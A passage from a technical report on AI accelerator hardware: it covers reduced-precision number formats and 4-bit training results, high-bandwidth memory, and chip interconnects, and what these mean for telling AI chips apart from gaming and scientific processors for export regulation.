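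With 4-bit inputs, the multiplier is such a small part of the unit that the estimate is a poor guide to the total. Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, designed matrix units for many combinations of formats and found that the accumulator, which keeps the running sum, took up 39 to 66 per cent of the arithmetic circuit. When they compared complete units with the same throughput, the FP4 unit had an area of 0.606 square millimetres and used 38.3 milliwatts, against 0.708 square millimetres and 64.5 milliwatts for FP8. FP4 therefore saved 41 per cent of the power but only 14 per cent of the area. The units were designed for small devices and only simulated, so the percentages may differ for a large GPU.

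Shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic, which is proportional to their length. Google's TPUs already multiplied in BF16 even when a program stored its data in FP32, but Wang and Kanwar report that using BF16 more widely, including for storage, made Google's standard models 4 to 47 per cent faster.

### FP16, BF16, TF32 and FP8

Each format divides its bits differently between range and precision. The name E4M3, for example, means four exponent bits and three stored significand bits, plus a sign bit.

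| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value, roughly | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 10^38 | 0.00098 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP16 is a general-purpose standard that predates its use in AI, and its range is too narrow for some of the values in training. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, a measure of how changing the weight would affect the error. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero and the weight stops changing. Programmers avoid this with loss scaling. They multiply the error by a factor such as 1,024 before calculating the gradients, which raises this gradient to about 0.00001. They then divide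 the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights.

Google designed BF16 to remove the problem. Its engineers had found that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the significand, so they kept all eight exponent bits of FP32 and cut the significand to seven stored bits. BF16 is accurate to only two or three decimal digits, but it can replace FP32 in most networks without loss scaling.

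TF32, which NVIDIA introduced with the Ampere generation in 2020, uses only 19 bits despite its name, combining the range of BF16 with the precision of FP16. It lets programs that keep their data in FP32 use the tensor cores, which shorten each input before multiplying it. TF32 is therefore not precise enough for scientific work that needs the seven digits of FP32.

FP8 arrived with NVIDIA's Hopper generation in 2022, in two versions called E4M3 and E5M2. Developers have often used E4M3 for weights and for activations, the values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. Because FP8 has so little range, software multiplies the data by a scale factor to fit it into the format and later divides the result by the same factor.

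### One scale for a block of numbers

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If a whole matrix shared one scale factor, a few large values would make most of the others round to zero. Chips therefore store 4-bit numbers in small blocks, each with its own scale factor.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardised this approach in 2023 as the MX formats, which have elements of 8, 6 or 4 bits. In MXFP4, each block of 32 FP4 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so the average is 4.25 bits per number. The scale is always a power of two. This simplifies the hardware, because multiplying by the scale only changes the exponent, but the scale can be almost twice as large as the block needs.

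NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers and stores each block's scale in E4M3, which can represent values between powers of two. Because E4M3 has a limited range, NVFP4 adds an FP32 scale for the whole matrix. The format uses 4.5 bits per number, which is consistent with NVIDIA's estimate that FP8 needs about 1.8 times as much memory and FP16 about 3.5 times as much.

This example uses the procedure in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Suppose the largest value in a matrix is 26.88 and the largest in one block of 16 values is 0.88.

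1. The largest number that FP4 and an E4M3 scale can represent together is 6 × 448 = 2,688. The software divides this by 26.88, which gives a scale of 100 for the whole matrix.
2. The largest value in the block becomes 0.88 × 100 = 88. To bring 88 down to 6, the block needs a scale of 14.67. The nearest E4M3 number is 15.
3. The two scales together mean that one unit of FP4 stands for 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15. The software divides each value in the block by 0.15 and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 number.
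4. To recover a value, the chip multiplies the FP4 number by 0.15.

The table shows six of the block's 16 values. The last column shows the same values in MXFP4, where the scale has to go up to the next power of two, 0.25.

| Original | Divided by 0.15 | FP4 number | Recovered from NVFP4 | Recovered from MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 5.87 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 | −3.33 | −3 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
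| 0.31 | 2.07 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.17 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| −0.09 | −0.60 | −0.5 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in these six values add up to 0.145 in NVFP4 and 0.29 in MXFP4. MXFP4 happens to represent −0.50 exactly, but its scale is so large that no value in this block is stored as 6.

*Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) estimates that E4M3 scales increase a tensor core's area by 12.6 per cent compared with power-of-two scales, and that using blocks of 16 rather than 32 adds 2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues converted four small language models to 4 bits after training. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by an average of 45 per cent with power-of-two scales and 22.9 per cent with E4M3 scales. At 6 bits the choice of scale made almost no difference. Even the smaller increase at 4 bits is a large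 loss of quality, so developers have good reason to adapt a model to 4 bits during training.

### How training survives the errors

Training each layer of a network requires three matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, the gradients it passes back to the previous layer, and the gradients of its own weights. In NVIDIA's method, all three take NVFP4 inputs in most layers. The method uses several measures to limit the resulting errors.

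As in earlier tensor cores, the running sum stays in FP32. The tensor core multiplies the total for each pair of blocks by both blocks' scales before adding it to the sum.

The software also keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32 and makes a new 4-bit version from it for each multiplication. Each training step changes a weight only slightly. If a step adds 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, because the next number BF16 can represent is 1.0078. After 1,000 such steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1. In FP32 the small changes add up until the 4-bit version changes too.

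Rounding to the nearest number can also bias gradients. A scaled gradient of 2.2, for example, always rounds down to 2. NVIDIA instead uses stochastic rounding, which turns 2.2 into 3 one time in five and into 2 otherwise, so the results average 2.2. It uses this method only for gradients because the added randomness does more harm than good in weights and activations.

A single very large value can raise a block's scale so much that the other values round to zero. Before the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, the software applies a Hadamard transform, which replaces each group of 16 values with sums and differences of those values. For example, a value of 16 among 15 zeros becomes 16 values of 4 or −4. The software transforms both inputs in the same way, so the transforms cancel in the product.

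The forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows, and the backward pass reads it along its columns. Separate blocks for each direction would round the same weight differently, so NVIDIA uses a single scale for each 16 by 16 square of weights.

Some layers stay in higher precision throughout. When NVIDIA put all the large matrix multiplications of its 12-billion-parameter model into FP4, training diverged (the error grew instead of shrinking), so the company kept 16 per cent of these layers in BF16, most near the end of the network. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) white paper, on a later family of language models, adds several exceptions. The attention layers, which relate words in a text to each other, use BF16 for their main multiplications. One type of layer uses MXFP8 because NVFP4 turned up to 40 per cent of its values into zero. "4-bit training" therefore still needs a chip with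 fast 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

### Results from 8-bit and 4-bit training

Researchers judge these methods by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). They also train the same model in a longer format and report the difference in loss as a percentage.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 that it could train a very large model with most matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. The model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In tests on two smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16.

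NVIDIA published the first 4-bit training run of comparable length in September 2025. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, both from October 2026, compare different methods. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the table gives the number of active parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap at the end | Source |
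|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | 2.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
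| 3 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | BF16 | 0.87% | *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4, best and worst methods | BF16 | 2.11% and 6.53% | *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* |

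The method matters as much as the format. In the last row, the main difference between the methods that gave 2.11 and 6.53 per cent is a Hadamard transform. These figures come from the last recorded batch of a single short run, so small differences between them mean little, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be noise. A smaller rounding error at each step also does not guarantee a better model. In the same work, NVFP4 was more accurate than MXFP4 in all 288 comparisons of one backward-pass calculation, but a hybrid method ended with a loss 2 per cent above that of the best MXFP4 method.

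A developer may have to train for considerably longer to close a 1 per cent gap in loss caused by 4-bit training. In NVIDIA's experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match the loss of NVFP4, which was about one percentage point lower. Training in 4 bits can still be worthwhile, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply matrices four to six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. It saves less time compared with FP8, and less still if a model spends much of its time on other operations.

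Benchmark results suggest the gap has little practical effect. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for the FP8 version. It did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, scoring 56.7 per cent against 59.5. NVIDIA suspects the coding result is partly noise.

According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model of that name entirely in NVFP4. A trial switch to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but not the benchmark scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes switches to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens for a larger model. The initial gap between the BF16 and NVFP4 versions was at most 0.28 per cent each time, but the BF16 versions had inherited weights from 4-bit training, so this figure may understate the full effect of NVFP4. When training later diverged, the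 BF16 version diverged too, so the 4-bit arithmetic at that stage was probably not the cause, although earlier 4-bit training could have contributed.

Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and the largest direct comparisons involve models far smaller than the leading ones. But NVIDIA also trains its own large models in NVFP4, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test would be.

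### Rubin's speed in each format

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, the GPU generation it is now shipping, show how far the company has shifted towards short formats. The last column applies the multiplier-area estimate from the start of this section.

| Format | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of FP64 speed | Multipliers in the area of one FP64 multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (training) | 35,000 | 1,060 | 702 |
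| FP8 | 17,500 | 530 | 176 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 4,000 | 121 | 23 and 44 |
| TF32 | 2,000 | 61 | 23 |
| FP32 | 130 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| FP64 | 33 | 1 | 1 |

NVIDIA also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for FP4 inference, but that figure assumes matrices with many zeros.

The last two columns would roughly agree if NVIDIA had given each format the same multiplier area, but the actual speeds for the formats from FP4 to TF32 are 1.5 to 5 times the estimate. The physics of multiplication therefore explains only part of their speed advantage over FP64. The rest reflects NVIDIA's choice to spend more of the chip on matrix units for short numbers. The company has also begun to favour 8 bits over 16. Halving a format's length has usually doubled the speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, but on Rubin, going from FP16 to FP8 more than quadruples it.

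A regulator could easily recognise Rubin as an AI chip from these ratios, but restricting only 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic would not make it too weak for AI. That restriction would cut its peak training speed to about a ninth, leaving 4,000 trillion BF16 operations per second, which is still about four times an H100's 16-bit speed.

### Who shares in the thousandfold gain

Dally breaks down the thousandfold gain in inference speed from the K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the breakdown to Blackwell, which brought the gain to 5,000 times.

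| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The factors multiply, and the 13 is 5,000 divided by the product of the others. Dally explained in the lecture that the K20X's generation used FP32 for neural networks because NVIDIA had designed those chips for graphics and scientific computing. Part of the gain therefore comes from removing precision that neural networks never needed.

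NVIDIA's supporters call this growth Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares different kinds of arithmetic. In one version, speed rises a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion FP16 operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, with zeros skipped, on a Blackwell chip. That is 138 per cent a year, based on only five GPUs. Measuring each format separately across 102 GPUs, they find growth of at most 73 per cent a year. They also argue that the trend cannot continue, because formats cannot keep getting shorter.

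Blackwell is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and skipping zeros doubles the figure. Without these two factors, the thousandfold gain is about 130-fold.

The objection about future growth is hard to dispute, since a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. Huang's law is easier to defend as a description of the past. If a network trained in FP4 works about as well as one trained in BF16, its owner has gained the extra speed. The results above mostly support this, apart from the extra work of closing the loss gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues also mix precisions to some extent, because they count TF32 as FP32. Their finding that FP32 speed doubles every 1.67 years therefore partly reflects a switch to 11-bit significands, which doesn't help a program that needs 24 bits.

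Graphics and simulation can benefit fully from the manufacturing improvements and the second die, which together account for a factor of 6 in the 5,000-fold gain. Most of their programs gain little from skipping zeros or matrix instructions. Games could use FP16 for some colour calculations but need FP32 for the positions of objects, so shorter formats might at best double the speed of part of the work. Neural networks inside games are an exception because they can use the same formats as other networks.

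Simulations can sometimes move from FP64 to FP32. Kashi and colleagues note that this can at most double the speed of a program limited by memory transfers, because it only halves the data to be moved. They cite tests of OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, in which FP32 made one simple case 1.29 to 1.87 times as fast. FP32 was accurate enough for most smooth flows but not always for turbulent ones. In another method for simulating fluids, storing values in 16 bits and calculating in 32 made the program 1.8 times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy. These gains are useful but far below the factor of 32 that AI obtained.

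NVIDIA's peak figures for the P100 of 2016 and for Rubin show that speed in the fastest format rose about 1,650-fold in ten years, from 21 trillion operations per second in FP16 to 35,000 trillion in FP4. FP32 speed rose about 12-fold and FP64 speed about 6-fold. Memory bandwidth rose 26-fold, to 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so simulations that depend on bandwidth have gained more from AI chips' faster memory than from their faster arithmetic.

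## High-bandwidth memory and links between chips

Since 2016, NVIDIA has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its main data-centre GPUs, rather than the GDDR in its gaming cards, and has connected the data-centre GPUs to each other with fast links. HBM distinguishes most AI accelerators from gaming cards, but scientific simulations need it for much the same reason as AI.

### How HBM works

HBM and GDDR are both types of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge, but they connect to the processor differently. On a gaming card, separate GDDR chips sit around the processor and connect to it through wires in the circuit board. These wires are wide, so only a few hundred fit, and each has to carry data very fast.

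HBM uses many more wires at a lower speed. The manufacturer stacks up to 16 memory dies and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias. The stack stands next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wires than a circuit board. The bandwidth of either kind of memory is

bandwidth in bytes per second = data pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

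NVIDIA's Rubin has eight HBM stacks with 2,048 pins each. Its 16,384 pins each carry 9.375 billion bits per second, for a total of 19,200 billion bytes per second (GB/s), or 19.2 trillion (TB/s). The GeForce RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025, has 512 pins that each carry 28 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s. Rubin's total is higher because it has 32 times as many pins, although each pin is only about a third as fast.

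NVIDIA had planned 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), NVIDIA lowered the speed per pin by 13 per cent in the final specification but left the arithmetic speeds unchanged.

The table shows the standard figures for each generation of HBM, taken from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

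| Generation | Year | Pins per stack | Billion bits per second per pin | GB/s per stack | Largest stack, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |

For ten years, all the growth in bandwidth per stack came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead. NVIDIA also increased the number of stacks on each GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on Rubin.

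### Bandwidth, capacity, energy and cost

The P100 of 2016 was NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU with HBM and had a memory bandwidth of 732 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare it with the M10, which had the highest bandwidth of the previous generation's GDDR cards at 333 GB/s. The M10 was a board with several GPUs, so the gap per GPU was even larger. But the P100 had 16 GB of memory against the M10's 32 GB, and HBM took some years to overtake GDDR in capacity.

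Since then, the bandwidth of NVIDIA's HBM cards has grown by 26.8 per cent a year and their capacity by 31.8 per cent, about 14 percentage points faster than for GDDR cards. Rubin now has nearly 11 times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090 and, at 288 GB, nine times the memory. Even so, across all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling every 3.4 years while FP16 speed has doubled every 1.4 years.

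HBM also uses less energy per byte, mainly because its wires are short. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivers 41 GB/s per watt, compared with 17 for LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones, and 4 for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. At those rates, Rubin's 19.2 TB/s takes about 470 watts with HBM4, and would take about 4,500 watts and more than 370 memory modules with DDR5. They don't compare GDDR, but it also has to drive fast signals across a circuit board.

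The main drawback of HBM is its price. Its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make and package. The price of DDR4 fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, before a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth has grown faster in cards with HBM, but that this lead nearly disappears when measured per dollar because those cards cost so much more. A buyer who can spread work over many cheap cards therefore gives up less than the figures for single cards suggest.

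### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together, which keeps the matrix units busy. In the second, called decode, it generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every weight it uses from memory. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

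*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested this formula on four NVIDIA GPUs. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, has 15.23 GB of weights in BF16. For each new token, the GPU must read these weights and the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and takes up 0.12 GB after 2,048 tokens. That is 15.35 GB in total. An H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, so it cannot generate more than 218 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its tensor cores are.

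The table's last column applies the share of the ceiling that Chen measured. Chen did not test the RTX 5090 or Rubin.

| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth, GB/s | Ceiling, tokens per second | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | GDDR | 300 | 20 | 16 |
| L40S | GDDR | 864 | 56 | 41 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR | 1,792 | 117 | – |
| A100 | HBM | 2,039 | 133 | 41 |
| H100 | HBM | 3,350 | 218 | 59 |
| Rubin | HBM | 19,200 | 1,251 | – |

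The L4 reached 81 per cent of its ceiling and the H100 only 27 per cent. Chen attributes much of the H100's shortfall to the host processor, which has to start many small programs for every token. This delay takes up much of the time on a fast GPU but very little on a slow one. Recording the sequence of programs once and replaying it made the H100 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent faster. For a small model with one user, the L40S, a GDDR card, did as well as the A100.

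Shorter number formats raise the maximum speed because the chip has fewer bytes to read. With 4-bit weights and well-matched software, the L4 generated 58 tokens per second, which is 3.6 times its BF16 speed and close to the H100's BF16 speed without the replay method. Two other 4-bit methods made the L4 at most 1.4 times as fast as it was in BF16, so the speedup also depends on the software.

Companies process requests from many users in batches, so that each weight read from memory serves everyone in the batch. In BF16, the arithmetic intensity for the weights roughly equals the number of users, and the H100 needs about 295 users to keep its tensor cores busy. But each user has a separate key-value cache. With 295 users and 2,048 tokens each, the caches of this model take up 35 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. Reading the weights and caches takes at least 15 milliseconds per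 step, while the matrix arithmetic on the weights takes about 4.5, so memory still limits speed. Longer texts add to the reading time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text, shift even more of the work to decode.

### Why simulation needs HBM and games do not

Memory bandwidth also limits most simulation programs. The seven-point grid update performs 0.5 operations per byte, so Rubin's memory allows 9.6 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the chip's FP64 peak of 33 trillion. An RTX 5090's memory allows 0.9 trillion.

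Measurements of real programs support this. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiled 47 workloads from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, including heat conduction, molecular dynamics and reactor physics. Memory bandwidth limited most of the workloads on AMD's MI355X, a data-centre GPU with strong FP64 performance.

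This result depends on the processor as well as the program. Świrydowicz and colleagues divided the 47 workloads into 131 kernels and estimated that about 50 would reach Rubin's FP64 limit before its memory limit. The estimate assumes the earlier figure of 22 TB/s, so the count may be slightly lower at 19.2 TB/s. The researchers work for AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, but their estimate for AMD's own MI455X is worse, at about 100 kernels. A scientist therefore gets the full benefit of HBM only if the chip also has enough FP64 hardware.

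HBM is useful for science even without a GPU. Intel built it into the Xeon Max, a general-purpose processor, and *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) examines HBM's effect on scientific programs.

Games do not need HBM. A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 has 8.3 million pixels, and at 120 frames per second the RTX 5090 can move about 1,800 bytes for every pixel of every frame. Caches further reduce the bandwidth needed, because neighbouring pixels often use the same parts of an image. AMD sold some gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019 but then returned to GDDR. The division between gaming and data-centre memory therefore reflects price and demand, although it has been stable for years.

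HBM is a good way to distinguish AI chips from gaming chips, because gamers can manage without it and a regulator can easily check for the memory stacks beside the processor. But a rule based on HBM alone would also cover the processors that scientists use for climate models and fluid dynamics.

### Links that join many GPUs

The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, even with HBM. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store a BF16 weight, its gradient, an FP32 master copy and two running averages that guide the updates. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 10.7 TB, which would take the memory of 38 Rubin GPUs or 336 RTX 5090s, not counting the data that passes between layers.

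NVIDIA connects GPUs with NVLink, which it introduced with the P100 at 160 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions. The Blackwell generation reached 1.8 TB/s, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack-scale AI architecture*. NVIDIA first announced 3.6 TB/s for Rubin but now lists 3 TB/s. The NVL72 rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs through NVLink switches and has 20.7 TB of HBM in total. Engineers call NVLink a scale-up link because it makes many GPUs work like one large one. Racks are connected by an ordinary network, called the scale-out network, which provides 0.45 TB/s per GPU.

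Large training runs need the faster links because GPUs that share a layer must exchange results before the next layer can start. For example, eight Rubin GPUs might split a layer with two matrices (16,384 by 65,536 and 65,536 by 16,384) and process 8,192 tokens in BF16.

1. The layer takes 35 trillion operations, or 4.4 trillion per GPU. At Rubin's peak of 4,000 trillion per second, this takes 1.1 milliseconds.
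2. Each GPU now has a partial sum for every number in the output. There are 134 million of these numbers, which take up 268 million bytes.
3. To add up the partial sums, the GPUs each take charge of one eighth of the output. Every GPU sends the other seven their shares, totals its own eighth, and sends the finished result to the others. In all, each GPU sends 470 million bytes.
4. NVLink carries 1.5 TB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes 0.31 milliseconds. Over the network between racks it would take 2.1 milliseconds, almost twice as long as the arithmetic.

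Training repeats these exchanges for every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, add another exchange, because a token may need an expert on another GPU. Groups of GPUs that train on different data depend less on fast links, because they combine their gradients only once per training step. Large clusters therefore use NVLink within a rack and the slower network between racks.

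The link speed a chip needs rises in proportion to its arithmetic speed. In the example, a GPU a tenth as fast as Rubin would take 11 milliseconds for the same arithmetic and would need only a much slower link.

Other companies have their own scale-up links. Google, for example, connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in a single system, with direct links between neighbouring chips.

For text generation, the delay of each message can matter more than bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent. Eight Rubin GPUs could read Qwen-2.5-7B from memory in 0.1 milliseconds. The model has 28 layers, and splitting each layer across the GPUs typically requires two exchanges per token. If each exchange took two microseconds, the delays would add 0.11 milliseconds and more than halve the speed. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend designing inference networks for short delays, even if that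 reduces bandwidth.

### What simulation and games need from links

Many simulations send far less data between processors. Each GPU holds a block of the grid and needs from other GPUs only the values just outside that block. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 points with one FP64 value per point, a seven-point update moves 16 billion bytes through memory, which takes Rubin 0.83 milliseconds. The block's six faces contain only 48 million bytes, which the network between racks can send in 0.21 milliseconds while the GPU updates the interior. Doubling each side multiplies the block's volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so bigger blocks depend even less on the network.

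Some simulations do need fast links. A Fourier transform over a whole grid sends data from every processor to every other. When many processors share a small problem, they also spend much of their time waiting for messages, as Frontier's did when it simulated small samples of metal.

For science, NVIDIA offers the NVL4, which connects four Rubin GPUs instead of 72, and promises up to four times the simulation performance of the Hopper generation. It also advertises the NVL4 for AI training and inference, and the GPUs are the same model as in the 72-GPU system. The number of linked GPUs is therefore some evidence of a system's likely use, but linking only four does not prevent a buyer from using the system for AI.

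Games normally run on a single card. NVIDIA has left NVLink out of its gaming cards since the 2022 generation, and these cards now exchange data over PCI Express, the connection that links them to the rest of the computer. Fast scale-up links are a better sign of large-scale AI than HBM is, because games don't use them and many simulations can do without them.

### AI chips without HBM

Some AI chips avoid HBM by keeping their data in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU has 0.5 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, almost eight times that of Rubin's memory. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that this design is appealing because, during decode, using power for bandwidth produces more tokens than using it for arithmetic.

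SRAM's weakness is its limited capacity. Storing Qwen-2.5-7B in BF16 takes 31 of these chips, and matching the memory of one Rubin takes 576. Ma and Patterson point out that Groq and Cerebras both began with SRAM-only designs and later had to add external memory because language models had outgrown those designs.

NVIDIA now combines the two approaches. Its Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 LPUs with 128 GB of SRAM in total and works alongside Rubin GPUs on every layer of a model. NVIDIA (2026) announced the rack in March for release in the second half of the year. A rule that identified AI chips by their HBM would not cover the LPX rack, although for the largest models NVIDIA pairs the rack with GPUs that the rule would cover.

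GDDR is a more practical alternative for many buyers. NVIDIA sells the L4, the L40S and the newer RTX PRO 6000 Server for data centres. All three use GDDR, have designs closely related to NVIDIA's gaming chips, and are well suited to running small and medium-sized models.

NVIDIA also planned a GDDR chip for the largest models, the Rubin CPX. It was the most powerful GDDR-based AI chip in the company's plans, and was to handle only prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth, leaving decode to GPUs with HBM. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* gives the original design as 128 GB of GDDR7 and 30,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. But Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports that the chip is now due in early 2027 with HBM4 instead.

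By Ma and Patterson's figures, low-power LPDDR memory provides about five times as many gigabytes per watt as HBM4, but less than half the bandwidth per watt. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200, an inference card with 768 GB of LPDDR, for 2026. Intel announced Crescent Island, an inference GPU with 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Such cards can hold large models at low cost, but they generate text more slowly for each user than a GPU with HBM.

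These alternatives matter most for inference. Training needs a lot of memory that is fast to both read and write, and the leading training chips, including Rubin and Google's TPUs, all use HBM.

### Shared and specific manufacturing inputs

Gaming chips and AI accelerators both begin as logic wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints processors. TSMC makes both for NVIDIA, using closely related processes for the Blackwell generation. A limit on advanced logic wafers would therefore affect games, science and AI. Memory supply is partly shared too, because the companies that make HBM also make GDDR and ordinary DRAM and can shift production between them.

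HBM stacking and advanced packaging are specific to AI and supercomputing chips, and a gaming card with GDDR needs neither. Advanced packaging includes mounting the HBM stacks and the processor on an interposer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that shortages of interposers, stacking capacity and HBM have repeatedly limited production of AI accelerators.

NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Each NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory apiece, or 576 stacks, so 1,000 racks a month require 576,000 stacks.

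The shortage has begun to affect chip design. In August, Li (2026) reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that NVIDIA was testing versions of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that NVIDIA was moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight.

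Restricting HBM and advanced packaging is therefore a better way to slow AI without affecting games than restricting logic wafers, and US export rules already cover HBM. Supercomputers would need an exemption, because they depend on the same supplies. A developer cut off from HBM could still build SRAM-based inference chips from ordinary logic wafers, but would need hundreds of them to match the memory capacity of a single Rubin.

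## The decline of double-precision hardware

Double-precision (FP64) speed on NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPUs rose for more than a decade and then fell. The B300 of 2025 performs about 1.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, fewer than the K40 of 2013. Rubin, the next generation, raises this to 33 trillion, about half the rate the H100 of 2022 could reach on dense matrices.

### FP64 speed from the P100 to Rubin

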